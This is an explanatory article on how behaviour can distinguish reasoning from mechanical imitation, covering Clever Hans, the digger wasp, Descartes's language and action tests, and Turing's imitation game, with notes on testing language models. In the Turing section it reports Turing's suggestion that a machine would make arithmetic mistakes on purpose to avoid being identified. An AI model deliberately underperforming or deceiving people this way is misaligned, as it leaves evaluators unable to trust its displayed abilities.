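# Telling reasoning from mechanical imitation by behaviour: Descartes's language test, the Turing test and later experiments

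## What the tests try to tell apart

Reasoning is working out what to say or do from what a situation means, by a method that carries over to situations new to the reasoner. Observers can't see reasoning in others directly, only what a person, an animal or a machine says and does. Much behaviour that looks reasoned is mechanical imitation, which means it comes from a stored reply, a fixed routine, an outside cue or a surface pattern picked up from earlier examples. René Descartes proposed two tests to tell reasoning from imitation in 1637. Alan Turing followed in 1950 with the imitation game, a text conversation in which a judge must tell a machine from a human being. Researchers now look for the same distinction in experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

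### Clever Hans

One of the clearest cases is that of Hans, a trotting horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting him in 1904. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also seemed to read German, tell the time, give the weekday of a date and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Von Osten took no fee, and he had spent four years teaching Hans with wooden pins and a counting frame, much as one would teach a child. Strangers got right answers from Hans while von Osten was away. That September, thirteen people, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager who knew the usual tricks, watched for signals and declared that they could find none.

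The explanation came from a second investigation that autumn, directed by Stumpf. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives the full account of the experiments, most of which Oskar Pfungst conducted himself. In some trials the questioner knew the answer, and in others nobody present did. To test reading, Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans answered correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the numeral, but in only 8% of 49 trials when only the horse could see the card. In one run, with von Osten asking, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that nobody else had seen, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew the number. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans heard both. He got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial together so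 that the failures could not be explained by the horse being tired or uncooperative.

Hans therefore depended on something that the questioner supplied. To find out which sense was involved, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of 35 trials when he could not. Pfungst left another eleven trials undecided because Hans strained so hard to see round the blinders that nobody could be sure whether he had succeeded. Since Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort could not explain the difference.

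Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number the questioner expected, his tension eased and his head jerked upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's own jerk was a fifth of a millimetre at most. He then checked the explanation by making the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head a little, Hans began tapping in 29 of 30 trials, and when he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans also tapped faster the lower a questioner bent, and von Osten bent lower for large numbers. This explained why Hans tapped faster when the answer was large, which admirers had read as a sign of intelligence, as if he were trying to get through a tedious job.

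Clever Hans's questioners did not cue the horse on purpose. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while each of 25 people concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of head movement, and hardly any of them noticed doing so.

### Finding a situation where the explanations part

Hans's many right answers did not show whether he could calculate, because a horse that watched the questioner's head would have given the same answers. Pfungst stated this rival explanation and then looked for a new context in which a reasoner should still succeed but the suspected routine should fail. He tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer.

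A test can also look for success where a real pupil would fail, on material nobody has taught him. Von Osten never gave Hans a harder lesson until the horse had mastered the one before. Pfungst remarks that if von Osten had skipped ahead and asked for the logarithm of 1000, he would have been amazed to find that Hans had no difficulty with it. A horse that takes its answers from the questioner doesn't need to have been taught the material.

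Pfungst claimed too much for his test. He held that a right answer to a question whose answer nobody present knew could come only from a rational process. But two writers of the time had already argued that Hans merely had an enormous memory, and a horse that had memorised its sums would also have answered correctly. Hans failed, which counted against both memory and calculation, but a pass would not have shown whether he was remembering or calculating. Passing a test rules out only the rival explanation that its designer had in mind.

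Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply to machines a distinction that cognitive scientists draw between performance, what a system does on a given task, and competence, the underlying ability. A system can pass a test without having the ability in question, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to that ability. To avoid mistaking the second kind of result for a lack of ability, Pfungst compared how Hans did in blinders when he could see the questioner with how he did in blinders when he could not. Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count or read, but declined to conclude that no animal has any trace of conceptual thought.

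### Four kinds of imitation

Hans relied on an outside cue. A new context exposes such reliance if everyone who could give the cue is absent, or if the subject cannot perceive them.

A stored reply is an answer paired in advance with a question. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve times twelve answers as quickly as someone who can multiply, and the difference shows only when a question falls outside the table, such as 17 times 23. The new context here is a question whose answer nobody could have stored in advance.

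A learned surface pattern is harder to catch, because it does extend to new cases. The imitator relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer instead of on what makes the answer right. Millière and Buckner describe an example from linguistics, in which a system has to continue the words "The keys to the cabinet". A system that has learned only to make the verb agree with the nearest noun will be right about most English sentences but will wrongly choose "is" here. A system that tracks the subject of the sentence will choose "are". The example concerns grammar more than reasoning, but tests of reasoning can also use cases in which the surface feature points to a wrong answer. Modern language models do well on a wide range of such grammatical tests.

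The fourth kind is a fixed routine, in which each step sets off the next whether or not it still serves a purpose. An interruption that makes one of the steps pointless should expose it. The stock example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone as if to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the popular version of the story, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge told in 1963, she does this every time the cricket is moved, forty times on one occasion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent.

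The observations are much more mixed. Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, but he also reported that wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few removals. He treated these wasps as an exceptional minority. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, later watched a wasp of a related species stop repeating the routine after a handful of trials. Wooldridge's probable source gave the Peckhams' result directly after Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out. In the most careful study Keijzer discusses, published by Jane Brockmann in 1985, 31 wasps each had their prey moved up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke the pattern by pulling the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four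 did not finish for other reasons.

Brockmann thought the wasp's repeated visits to the burrow were useful, because prey can easily jam in the burrow if she pulls it in backwards. Some digger wasps also go inside to turn round. If each visit is useful, repeating it is not obviously a mistake, and a wasp that reasoned might do the same. To design the test and interpret its results, the experimenter has to know what a reasoner would do in the new context, which is easy to get wrong with an animal whose practical problems are so unlike our own.

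### How much a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often an imitator would pass too. The point can be put in figures, all of them invented for the purpose. Suppose that before the test a system is as likely to be a reasoner as an imitator, and that a reasoner passes 90% of the time and an imitator 80%. Out of 100 reasoners and 100 imitators, 90 reasoners and 80 imitators pass, so the probability that a system which has passed is a reasoner is

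90 / (90 + 80) ≈ 0.53.

The test has moved the odds hardly at all. Now change one figure, so that the imitator passes only 10% of the time. The probability after a pass becomes

90 / (90 + 10) = 0.90.

The second test separates the reasoner from the imitator better than the first only because the imitator does worse on it. The reasoner does no better than before. A new context is therefore more useful than a harder or more impressive task that leaves the gap between the two pass rates unchanged.

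Repeating the weak test usually adds less evidence than it appears to, because the passes are seldom independent. If they were, ten in a row on the first test would raise the probability to about 0.76. But whatever gets an imitator through once is likely to be there the next time, just as the horse could watch the questioner's head every day in von Osten's courtyard. The 10% in the second test is also an estimate, and it applies to one kind of imitator. Blinders lower the pass rate of a horse that watches for signals, but not of one that has memorised the answers.

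### Reasoning in people, animals and language models

Reasoning is easy to confuse with intelligence, understanding and consciousness, especially because, as Millière and Buckner note, authors in different disciplines use terms such as "reasoning" and "understanding" differently. Intelligence is the wider capacity to learn and to handle many kinds of task well, and it draws on memory and perception as well as reasoning. Understanding is grasping what words or situations mean. Reasoning starts from understanding, but one can understand a remark without inferring anything from it. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, and whether a system has any is a separate question from whether it can work out an answer.

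Most of the recent tests concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it on a collection of text, often trillions of words, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After this first stage, the model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developers train it further on sample exchanges and on answers that people have ranked. To produce a reply, the model computes probabilities for the next token from the whole conversation so far. The software picks a likely token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats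 the computation on the longer text until the reply is complete.

A tester may suspect a system with this history of giving stored replies or of following surface patterns. Its training text may contain the very questions the tester asks, a problem known as contamination. Millière and Buckner report that models do memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity for memorising is limited and they also produce text found nowhere in their training data, so storage cannot explain everything they produce. They take more seriously the view that models succeed on problems sufficiently similar to their training examples and become unreliable on problems that differ more. They also reject the sceptics' inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce prediction error, and acquiring a general method for solving some class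 of problems might be one way to reduce it. Developers cannot tell from the training procedure whether a particular model has acquired such a method, so they have to study the trained model.

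## Descartes's two tests

Descartes asked what a machine could never do, however skilfully built, and took the ability to do it as the mark of reason. He made the argument in a short passage near the end of Part Five of *A Discourse on Method* (1637), after several pages on the heart and the movement of the blood.

Those pages present the living body as a machine. Descartes supposed that a very fine fluid, called the animal spirits, rose from the heart to the brain and flowed on into the muscles. He used this fluid to explain sleep, hunger and many movements of the limbs without appealing to the will. He thought that nobody who knew automata would find this strange. Carchidi, in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, draws on the historian Jessica Riskin to show how common automata were. Churches and cathedral clocks had lifelike mechanical people, animals and angels. Descartes reasoned that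 if craftsmen could get so much movement out of a few parts, God could get far more out of the bones, nerves and muscles of an animal. He concluded that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape. But he gave two tests that would expose a machine in human form.

### The passage of 1637

In setting out the language test, Descartes grants that a machine could utter words, even words suited to what someone does to its body. It might ask what a person wants if he touches it in one place, and cry out that he is hurting it if he touches it in another. Such speech is stimulus-bound, meaning that what has just happened to the machine determines what it says. Descartes denies that the machine could arrange words in varied ways to answer what people say to it, as even the dullest human being can. Massey, in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially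 for animal mind)*, follows the French closely here in saying that the machine would have to respond to the meaning of everything anyone might say in its presence.

A doll built on Descartes's plan would seem lifelike to a visitor who only prodded it, but it would fail as soon as the visitor asked whether the second prod had hurt more than the first. To pass, it would have to respond to any remark the visitor might make. Descartes asks only for the kind of answer that everybody manages, which takes no wit or learning.

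The action test applies the same idea to actions other than speech. Descartes accepts that machines might do many things as well as people do, or better, but he argues that they would fail at others, and that these failures would show they acted from the arrangement of their organs and not from knowledge. He calls reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He thinks it "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough different organs to act in every situation in life as reason enables people to.

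### The argument in steps

Set out in full, with the unstated parts supplied, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A machine acts only through the arrangements of its parts.
2. Any machine has a finite number of such arrangements.
3. Each arrangement produces suitable behaviour on one kind of occasion only.
4. The occasions of human life, including the things people may say to one another, are without limit.
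5. So every machine will meet occasions for which it has no arrangement, and there it will fail.
6. Reason serves on every occasion.
7. So whatever acts suitably on all occasions acts from reason, and not merely from the arrangement of its parts.

Descartes offers this reasoning for the action test and gives no separate argument for the language test, but the same reasoning would apply there, since a remark in conversation is another kind of occasion. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, finds two limits on machines in the passage. The same stimulus must always produce the same response, and the circumstances in which a machine can behave appropriately are finite in number and fixed once it is assembled. Abramson points out that a machine with both limits cannot learn, since it can neither improve a poor response nor acquire a new one.

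"Morally" here refers to practical certainty, not ethics. Abramson explains the word from Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), where something is morally certain if it is certain enough for ordinary life, though not absolutely certain. For example, people who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have been deceiving them. A morally impossible machine is therefore one that nobody need expect to meet, though the idea of it contains no contradiction. Descartes uses the phrase only in the action test. He says of the language test that we cannot conceive of a machine that would pass it, which sounds stronger, so Abramson has to assume that the same qualification applies to both. The assumption is reasonable, because Descartes's only argument is about how many arrangements a machine could hold, and such an argument can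 show only practical impossibility.

### Parrots, magpies and deaf people

Descartes then applied the tests to animals. Magpies and parrots have the organs needed to pronounce words, but they do not speak in a way that shows they understand what they say. People born deaf and mute lack the organs that others use for speech, yet they invent signs and teach them to those who live with them. Descartes used these cases to argue that a lack of suitable organs does not explain why animals do not converse.

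He then argued that animals have no reason at all, rather than a little. He held that animals of one species differ in capacity, as people do, and that speech requires very little reason. If apes had some reason, the best of them should therefore speak as well as the dullest child, and none does. This argument assumes that apes and people share a single scale of ability on which the best apes would overlap with the least able people. But an ape might reason well about fruit and rivals and have no capacity for language.

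Nine years later Descartes defined more exactly what kind of speech he meant. In a letter of November 1646 to William Cavendish, the Marquess of Newcastle (in his *Correspondence*), he wrote that the only outward actions that show a body is more than a self-moving machine are words or other signs that relate to a matter that has come up and do not express a passion. He included "other signs" to cover deaf people. The requirement that the words relate to something excludes parrots but not the mad, whose talk has a topic even when it does not follow reason. Descartes was therefore testing for the presence of thought, so someone who argued absurdly would still pass.

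The rule about passions excludes cries of joy and sadness, and whatever people train animals to do. Descartes's example is a magpie that says hello when its mistress approaches. If she has always given it a titbit for saying the word, the greeting expresses the bird's wish to eat. He likewise attributes the tricks of dogs, horses and monkeys to fear, hope or joy.

This rule is hard to apply from outside because an observer hears the greeting but cannot see the wish behind it. People also speak from wishes, as when a hungry guest asks when dinner will be ready. The explanation of the magpie's greeting is more useful to a tester. If the bird has merely linked one word with one reward, it will have nothing different to say when its mistress comes in soaked with rain, whereas the guest might ask whether she had lost her umbrella.

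By February 1649, when Descartes wrote to the English philosopher Henry More, he had become more cautious about animals. He still held that nobody could prove that they think, since the structure of their bodies could account for everything they do. But he did not believe anyone could prove that they don't think, because the human mind does not reach into their hearts. He therefore weighed probabilities. The only argument he found for thought in animals was that they have eyes, ears and tongues like ours and so probably have sensation like ours, which in humans includes thought. He gave several arguments against it. People can build automata that move without thought, so nature might well produce better ones. In convulsions, the human body moves violently in spite of the mind. He also thought it more probable that worms and flies move like machines than that they have immortal souls, though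 this argument works only for those who agree that whatever thinks must be immortal. His main argument was that no animal had ever used real speech, which he called the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body.

In 1637 Descartes treated the silence of animals as proof that they have no reason. In 1646 he treated it as very strong evidence, and in 1649 as the best of several probable arguments. He was right to weaken the claim, because even if nothing without reason can speak, silence shows a lack of reason only if everything with reason speaks. Descartes supported that separate claim by observing human beings. Some scholars now hold that language is a tool for communication and that thought does not need it, a view that Carchidi disputes. If they are right, silence is poor evidence against thought, even though speech may still be good evidence for it.

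### Cordemoy and La Mettrie

The French philosopher Géraud de Cordemoy applied the language test to the people around him. In a discourse on speech published in 1668, he resolved not to attribute souls to bodies that looked like his own until he found signs that the arrangement of their organs could not explain. The sound of words was not enough, since echoes and parrots also produce it. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, quotes the conditions that would satisfy him. The others must make signs unrelated to the state they are in. Their signs must agree with those he has made to express his thoughts, and must give him new ideas that relate to what he had in mind. Their signs and his must also remain closely connected as the exchange goes on. If they met these conditions, he would be unreasonable not to believe that they were like him.

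Cordemoy adds the requirement that replies be novel and connected over several turns. Suppose a traveller tells a stranger that the bridge is down, and the stranger suggests the ford. The traveller mentions that it has rained for a week, and the stranger withdraws the suggestion. A stored reply could explain the mention of the ford, since people often speak of fords when a bridge is down. The withdrawal is harder to explain, because it depends on both of the traveller's remarks, the stranger's own reply and what a week of rain does to a river. Still, Cordemoy's conclusion is about what it would be reasonable to believe, and he does not prove that no mechanism could keep up such an exchange.

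In 1747 the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *L'Homme machine* ("Man a Machine"), in which he extended Descartes's mechanical account of animals to human beings. Gunderson (1964), in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines*, picks out two of La Mettrie's suggestions. The first was that it might be possible to teach an ape to speak. The second, which started from the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical flute player and mechanical duck, was that "another Prometheus" might some day make a mechanical man that could talk.

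Descartes had pointed to the signs that deaf people invent without a teacher. La Mettrie, by contrast, is described in Arnaud's *Speaking Machines, the Trial of Articulation, and Deaf Education in Modern France* as an advocate of their potential for speech, around the time the first schools for deaf children were opening. If a person who had never spoken could be taught to speak, then an animal's silence might also be due to a lack of teaching.

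La Mettrie's suggestion exposes a gap in Descartes's evidence but does not refute him, because La Mettrie had no talking ape to show. Descartes had considered untaught animals and animals trained with titbits, but none that had been taught language for years. Even a talking ape would not have undermined the language test, since Descartes could have admitted that he was wrong about apes and still held that speech is the sign of thought. The mechanical man is a greater threat to his argument. If someone built one that answered sensibly whatever people said to it, the arrangement of its parts would have been enough to produce sensible answers, and the fifth step of the argument would be false.

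### One arrangement, many occasions

The third premise, that each arrangement serves one kind of occasion, is the weak one. Written addition is a counterexample. To add two numbers, one works from right to left, adding a digit from each number and a carry of 0 or 1, then writing down a digit and passing on a carry. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so a machine could add using a list of 200 entries and an instruction to move one column to the left and repeat. There are 10¹⁰ whole numbers of up to ten digits, counting zero, and so 10²⁰ sums of two such numbers. A machine with a separate arrangement for each sum would need 10²⁰ arrangements, but this one gets every sum right with its 200 entries and needs no new ones for longer numbers.

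In 1936 Turing found a far more general result. He described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. He showed that one such machine can compute whatever any other can, given a description of the other machine on its tape. Only the text on the tape has to change, not the machine's parts or its table. Carchidi sums up the result as infinite generation from finite means. Turing's machine is universal in a narrower sense than Descartes's reason, since it covers all computations and not all the occurrences of life. The theorem does not settle whether everything that reason does is computation. It also assumes as much tape as the work requires, while a real machine's memory is limited. But human memory and human lives are limited too, so this cannot be what separates people from machines.

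Linguists apply the same idea to sentences. A generative grammar is a finite set of rules that produces all the sentences of a language. Even two rules can produce infinitely many sentences. Suppose the first rule is that "the horse sleeps" is a sentence, and the second is that "Anna thinks that", followed by any sentence, is also a sentence. These rules produce "Anna thinks that the horse sleeps", then "Anna thinks that Anna thinks that the horse sleeps", and so on. Carchidi credits Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post with the mathematics that made such grammars possible. He writes that before them, nobody had the intellectual tools to address how a finite brain could produce an infinite range of expressions.

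Endless sentences about Anna would not pass the language test, however, because the test requires a sentence that suits what someone has just said, and a grammar does not choose one. Carchidi insists that computability theory helps to describe the system that makes free speech possible, but not how people use it, a distinction also central to Noam Chomsky's reading of Descartes. The adding machine gets a little further than the grammar, because each of its outputs answers the question put to it, though only within arithmetic. These examples remove a reason for thinking that machines must fail the test, but they do not show that any machine can pass it.

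González (2019), in *Classical AI linguistic understanding and the insoluble Cartesian problem*, reconstructs Descartes's argument with the premise that physical things can produce only finite, inflexible linguistic outputs. The claim about finite outputs is false, since a few rules can produce an unlimited number of sentences. The claim about inflexibility is less clear. An adding machine always follows the same routine, but its answer changes with the question. A machine that keeps a record of the conversation can also respond differently when a question is repeated, for example by pointing out that it has already replied. Flexibility depends on the particular routine, so the fact that machines are physical doesn't establish how flexible they can be.

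Descartes's own account of the body included more than a separate arrangement for each occasion. A few lines before the tests, he describes a bodily memory that keeps ideas and a bodily imagination, the "fantasy", that alters them and composes new ones. He says the fantasy can also move the limbs in ways suited to what the senses present, without guidance from the will. He does not explain why a mechanism that recombines ideas could not recombine words.

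The argument does work against a machine that stores a ready-made reply for every remark. A vocabulary of a thousand words gives 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ strings ten words long. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, the builder would have to prepare 10¹⁸ replies, which is morally impossible in Descartes's sense. In 1637, a store of replies was probably the most natural way to imagine a talking machine.

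### Clocks and uneven people

Descartes knew that animals do some things better than people, but this did not trouble him, because a clock made only of wheels and weights measures time better than people do by judgement. In the letter to Newcastle, he compares the swallows that come in spring to clocks, and adds honeybees and the orderly flight of cranes. He also notes that dogs and cats scratch the earth as if to bury their excrement but hardly ever bury it, and takes this as a sign that they act by instinct. The scratching might have a use, like the digger wasp's repeated visits to her burrow, but Descartes does not appear to have looked for one.

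In the *Discourse*, Descartes argues that animals' superior skill in some things is evidence that they lack reason. He holds that reason serves on every occasion, so an animal that owed its skill to reason would have more reason than any of us and should surpass us in everything. Yet the same animals show no skill at all in many other things. He concludes that their skill comes from nature, acting through the arrangement of their organs.

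People's abilities are also uneven, and a fine chess player may be unable to cook. If superior reason had to show in everything a person does, the chess player's victories would not be evidence of reason either. Descartes could answer that the chess player cooks badly, whereas the animal shows no skill at all in its other actions. Massey notes that *industrie*, the word for what the animals lack in those actions, can mean something like practical intelligence. A universal instrument is one that a person can apply to any task, even if it does not always succeed. A chess player who has never cooked can still read the recipe and turn down the heat when the food starts to burn.

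Descartes also denied that everything people do well comes from reason. He wrote to Newcastle that people often walk and eat without thinking about it, and that they put out their hands when they fall even if they have decided not to. He had heard that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across flooded rivers in which they would drown if awake. If so, the unevenness in human skill comes partly from reason and partly from habit and instinct.

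These replies save the action test but limit which failures count as evidence. A failure may come from a lack of knowledge or practice, or from an unfit body, so it is informative only when the task is close to one the subject does well and requires nothing else the subject lacks. A clock that strikes twelve has, in a sense, counted to twelve, but it cannot count twelve chairs. Giving it eyes would not help, since nothing in its mechanism applies to chairs. A child who has learned to count chairs can go on to count spoons or knocks at the door. Unlike the chess player's unevenness, the clock's is good evidence of a special arrangement, and researchers who give machines unfamiliar tasks look for something like it.

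### The tests as evidence

If a machine did answer everything people said to it, González thinks Descartes would have called it an ingenious contrivance that merely imitated human speech. Abramson reads both Descartes and Turing as believing that passing their tests implies some inner condition that a mind must have, and as leaving that implication open to empirical investigation. Abramson's reading fits the tests better. If every machine that passed were a contrivance by definition, speech could not be a certain sign of thought, because an observer would have to look inside the body before trusting what it said.

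Descartes had other arguments for separating mind from body, which a talking machine would not refute. In his *Meditations*, as González recounts, he argued that he could clearly conceive of himself as a thinking thing without a body, and that a body always has parts while a mind has none. Someone who accepted those arguments could respond to the machine by granting it a soul or by no longer treating speech as proof of one, while someone who rejected them could conclude that matter, suitably arranged, can reason.

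Without the third premise, a pass no longer proves anything, but it may still be strong evidence of reasoning. Descartes tried to show that practically no machine of any kind would pass. Without that proof, the strength of the evidence depends on what each kind of machine can do. A pass would have been strong evidence that the speaker was not one of the automata of his day, which could manage a few set phrases at best. It is much weaker evidence that the speaker is not a program that has learned from millions of human conversations.

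Nobody can test a machine on every possible remark, so any pass rests on a sample. Suppose that a machine goes wrong on one remark in a hundred, at random. The probability that it makes no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 over 100 remarks and 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 over 500, so the fault is much more likely to show in a longer conversation. But real faults tend to cluster on certain kinds of remark, and even 500 exchanges may reveal nothing if nobody makes a remark of that kind.

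## Turing's imitation game

A tester can put only a sample of remarks to a machine, so someone has to choose them and decide when the replies are good enough. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) left both to a human judge. He began with the question of whether machines can think. He refused to answer it by studying how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", which he compared to taking a Gallup poll, and instead replaced the question with a game.

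### The man, the woman and the machine

Turing first describes the game with three human players. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to cause a wrong answer. If asked about the length of his hair, the man might say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman can say that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help because the man can say the same.

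Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The original game therefore sets the standard for scoring the new one. For example, if men fooled the interrogator in 40 games out of 100, a machine that also did so in 40 would have done as well as the men. Jack Copeland says in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper that readers often miss this use of the original game.

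Turing is vague about whom the machine should imitate. At first it plays beside a woman, so some readers think it must pass for one. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, and in 1952 Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings in the paper, including one in which a machine imitates another machine. He argues that Turing was not laying down a protocol but deliberately varying the players, as a physicist varies the conditions of a thought experiment. Most later writers use "Turing test" to mean the version with a machine and a human of either sex.

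The players communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator cannot see, touch or hear them. Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, and saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. Witnesses may boast of their strength or beauty, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. The witnesses cannot see the interrogator either, so they cannot pick up cues from head movements, as Clever Hans did. The interrogator can still give an answer away in the wording of a question.

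Within these limits the interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, a witness asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge declines, saying it never could write poetry. Given a chess position, it finds mate in one after 15 seconds. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and 105621 is the answer one gets by forgetting to carry from the tens to the hundreds. Turing does not comment on the slip, but later in the paper he writes that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

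### The forecast and the jury

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The machine would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, roughly 6,000 times that of the computer then working at Manchester. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so the forecast could hold even if interrogators identified the machine noticeably more often than chance.

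The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Turing Test* separates the forecast from the test and treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable, although people often treat these figures as the pass mark. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, notes that Turing fixed neither a duration nor a number of games, and that commentators score the game in different ways. Suppose that interrogators correctly identify the machine in 65 games out of 100, and the man in the original game in 55 out of 100. The machine meets the 70% figure, but it fails if interrogators must do no better than chance. It also fails if it must fool them as often as the man did, since he fooled them 45 times and the machine only 35.

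The number of games matters too, because a small contest can make a poor machine appear to have reached the 70% mark. If interrogators have a 90% chance of spotting a machine in each game, and the games are independent, they will still spot it in seven or fewer of ten games about 7% of the time.

Turing described a different version in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. A jury replaces the single interrogator, and each juror questions one hidden witness at a time, so jurors cannot directly compare two witnesses. The jurors judge many times, and the machine passes if a considerable proportion of them mistake it for a man. Some of the witnesses are men, because jurors afraid of looking foolish might otherwise call every witness a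 machine without thinking. A very suspicious juror will also call some of the men machines, so the machine's score is hard to interpret without the men's scores.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts that Turing also said jurors could ask anything, and that their questions need not really be questions, any more than a barrister's are. When Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, Turing answered at least 100 years. That is hard to reconcile with his 1950 forecast unless he now had in mind a much harder test than five minutes with an average interrogator.

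### Jefferson and the parrot

Jefferson had given Turing much to answer in "The Mind of Mechanical Man", the Lister Oration he delivered at the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949. He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He also repeated Descartes's point about parrots.

Abramson argued in 2011, partly from Turing's personal papers, that Turing knew of Descartes's language test and probably had it in mind when he wrote the 1950 paper. The evidence includes Turing's copy of Jefferson's lecture, which Jefferson gave him and which is now in the archives of King's College, Cambridge. Gonçalves reports that Turing read it, probably around Christmas 1949, and marked the passage on Descartes in pencil.

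The pencil mark shows that Turing had come across the argument, but not that he took the game from it. In 1948 he had already described an imitation game in which the judge plays chess against a person and a chess program. Gonçalves offers several reasons for the change from chess to conversation. Turing had written in 1948 that learning languages would be the most impressive field for a thinking machine, because it is the most human. At a Manchester seminar in October 1949, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as a test because its rules can be fully specified. Jefferson, in his lecture, treated speech as the great divide between people and animals.

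The same lecture may have given Turing the idea for the human witness. Jefferson imagined a mechanical tortoise that could convince onlookers it was real, and remarked that another tortoise would find it a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate. Gonçalves suggests that Turing borrowed the idea of placing a real member of a species beside an artificial one, since the 1948 game already had a human rival but no player whose sex was in question. This is a plausible guess, but Turing never says so.

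### An oral examination about a sonnet

Turing objected that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, then nobody can be sure that other people think either. In practice, everyone politely assumes that they do. He expected that Jefferson would rather accept the test than doubt that other people think. He also pointed out that examiners already use a version of the test, without the second witness, in the viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether candidates understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion".

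He illustrates this with an imaginary witness who has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator asks whether Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the witness of Christmas, and the witness agrees that he does, in a way. The interrogator replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness doubts that the interrogator is serious, and explains that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

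The interrogator bases each question on the previous answer. When the witness objects that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, the interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does, so the witness must find another reason. The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and the interrogator offers Mr Pickwick and Christmas as an exception. To defend the generalisation, the witness has to see that "a winter's day" doesn't usually mean a day like Christmas. A candidate who had memorised a commentary on the sonnet might manage the remark about scansion, but would be unlikely to have a prepared reply about Mr Pickwick.

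If the interrogator in such an examination has 20 sensible things to say at each turn, a script covering four turns has to provide for 20⁴ = 160,000 conversations, and one covering ten turns for about ten trillion. Turing adds to Descartes's argument from numbers a way of choosing remarks that finds the gaps in a script early, which matters when the interrogator has only five minutes.

Turing wrote both sides of this conversation, so it illustrates a method and is not evidence that any machine could pass. The exchange is also famous now, and may appear many times in a language model's training text. An examiner using the method today would need another poem and another character in place of Mr Pickwick, and would have to base follow-up questions on the model's actual answers.

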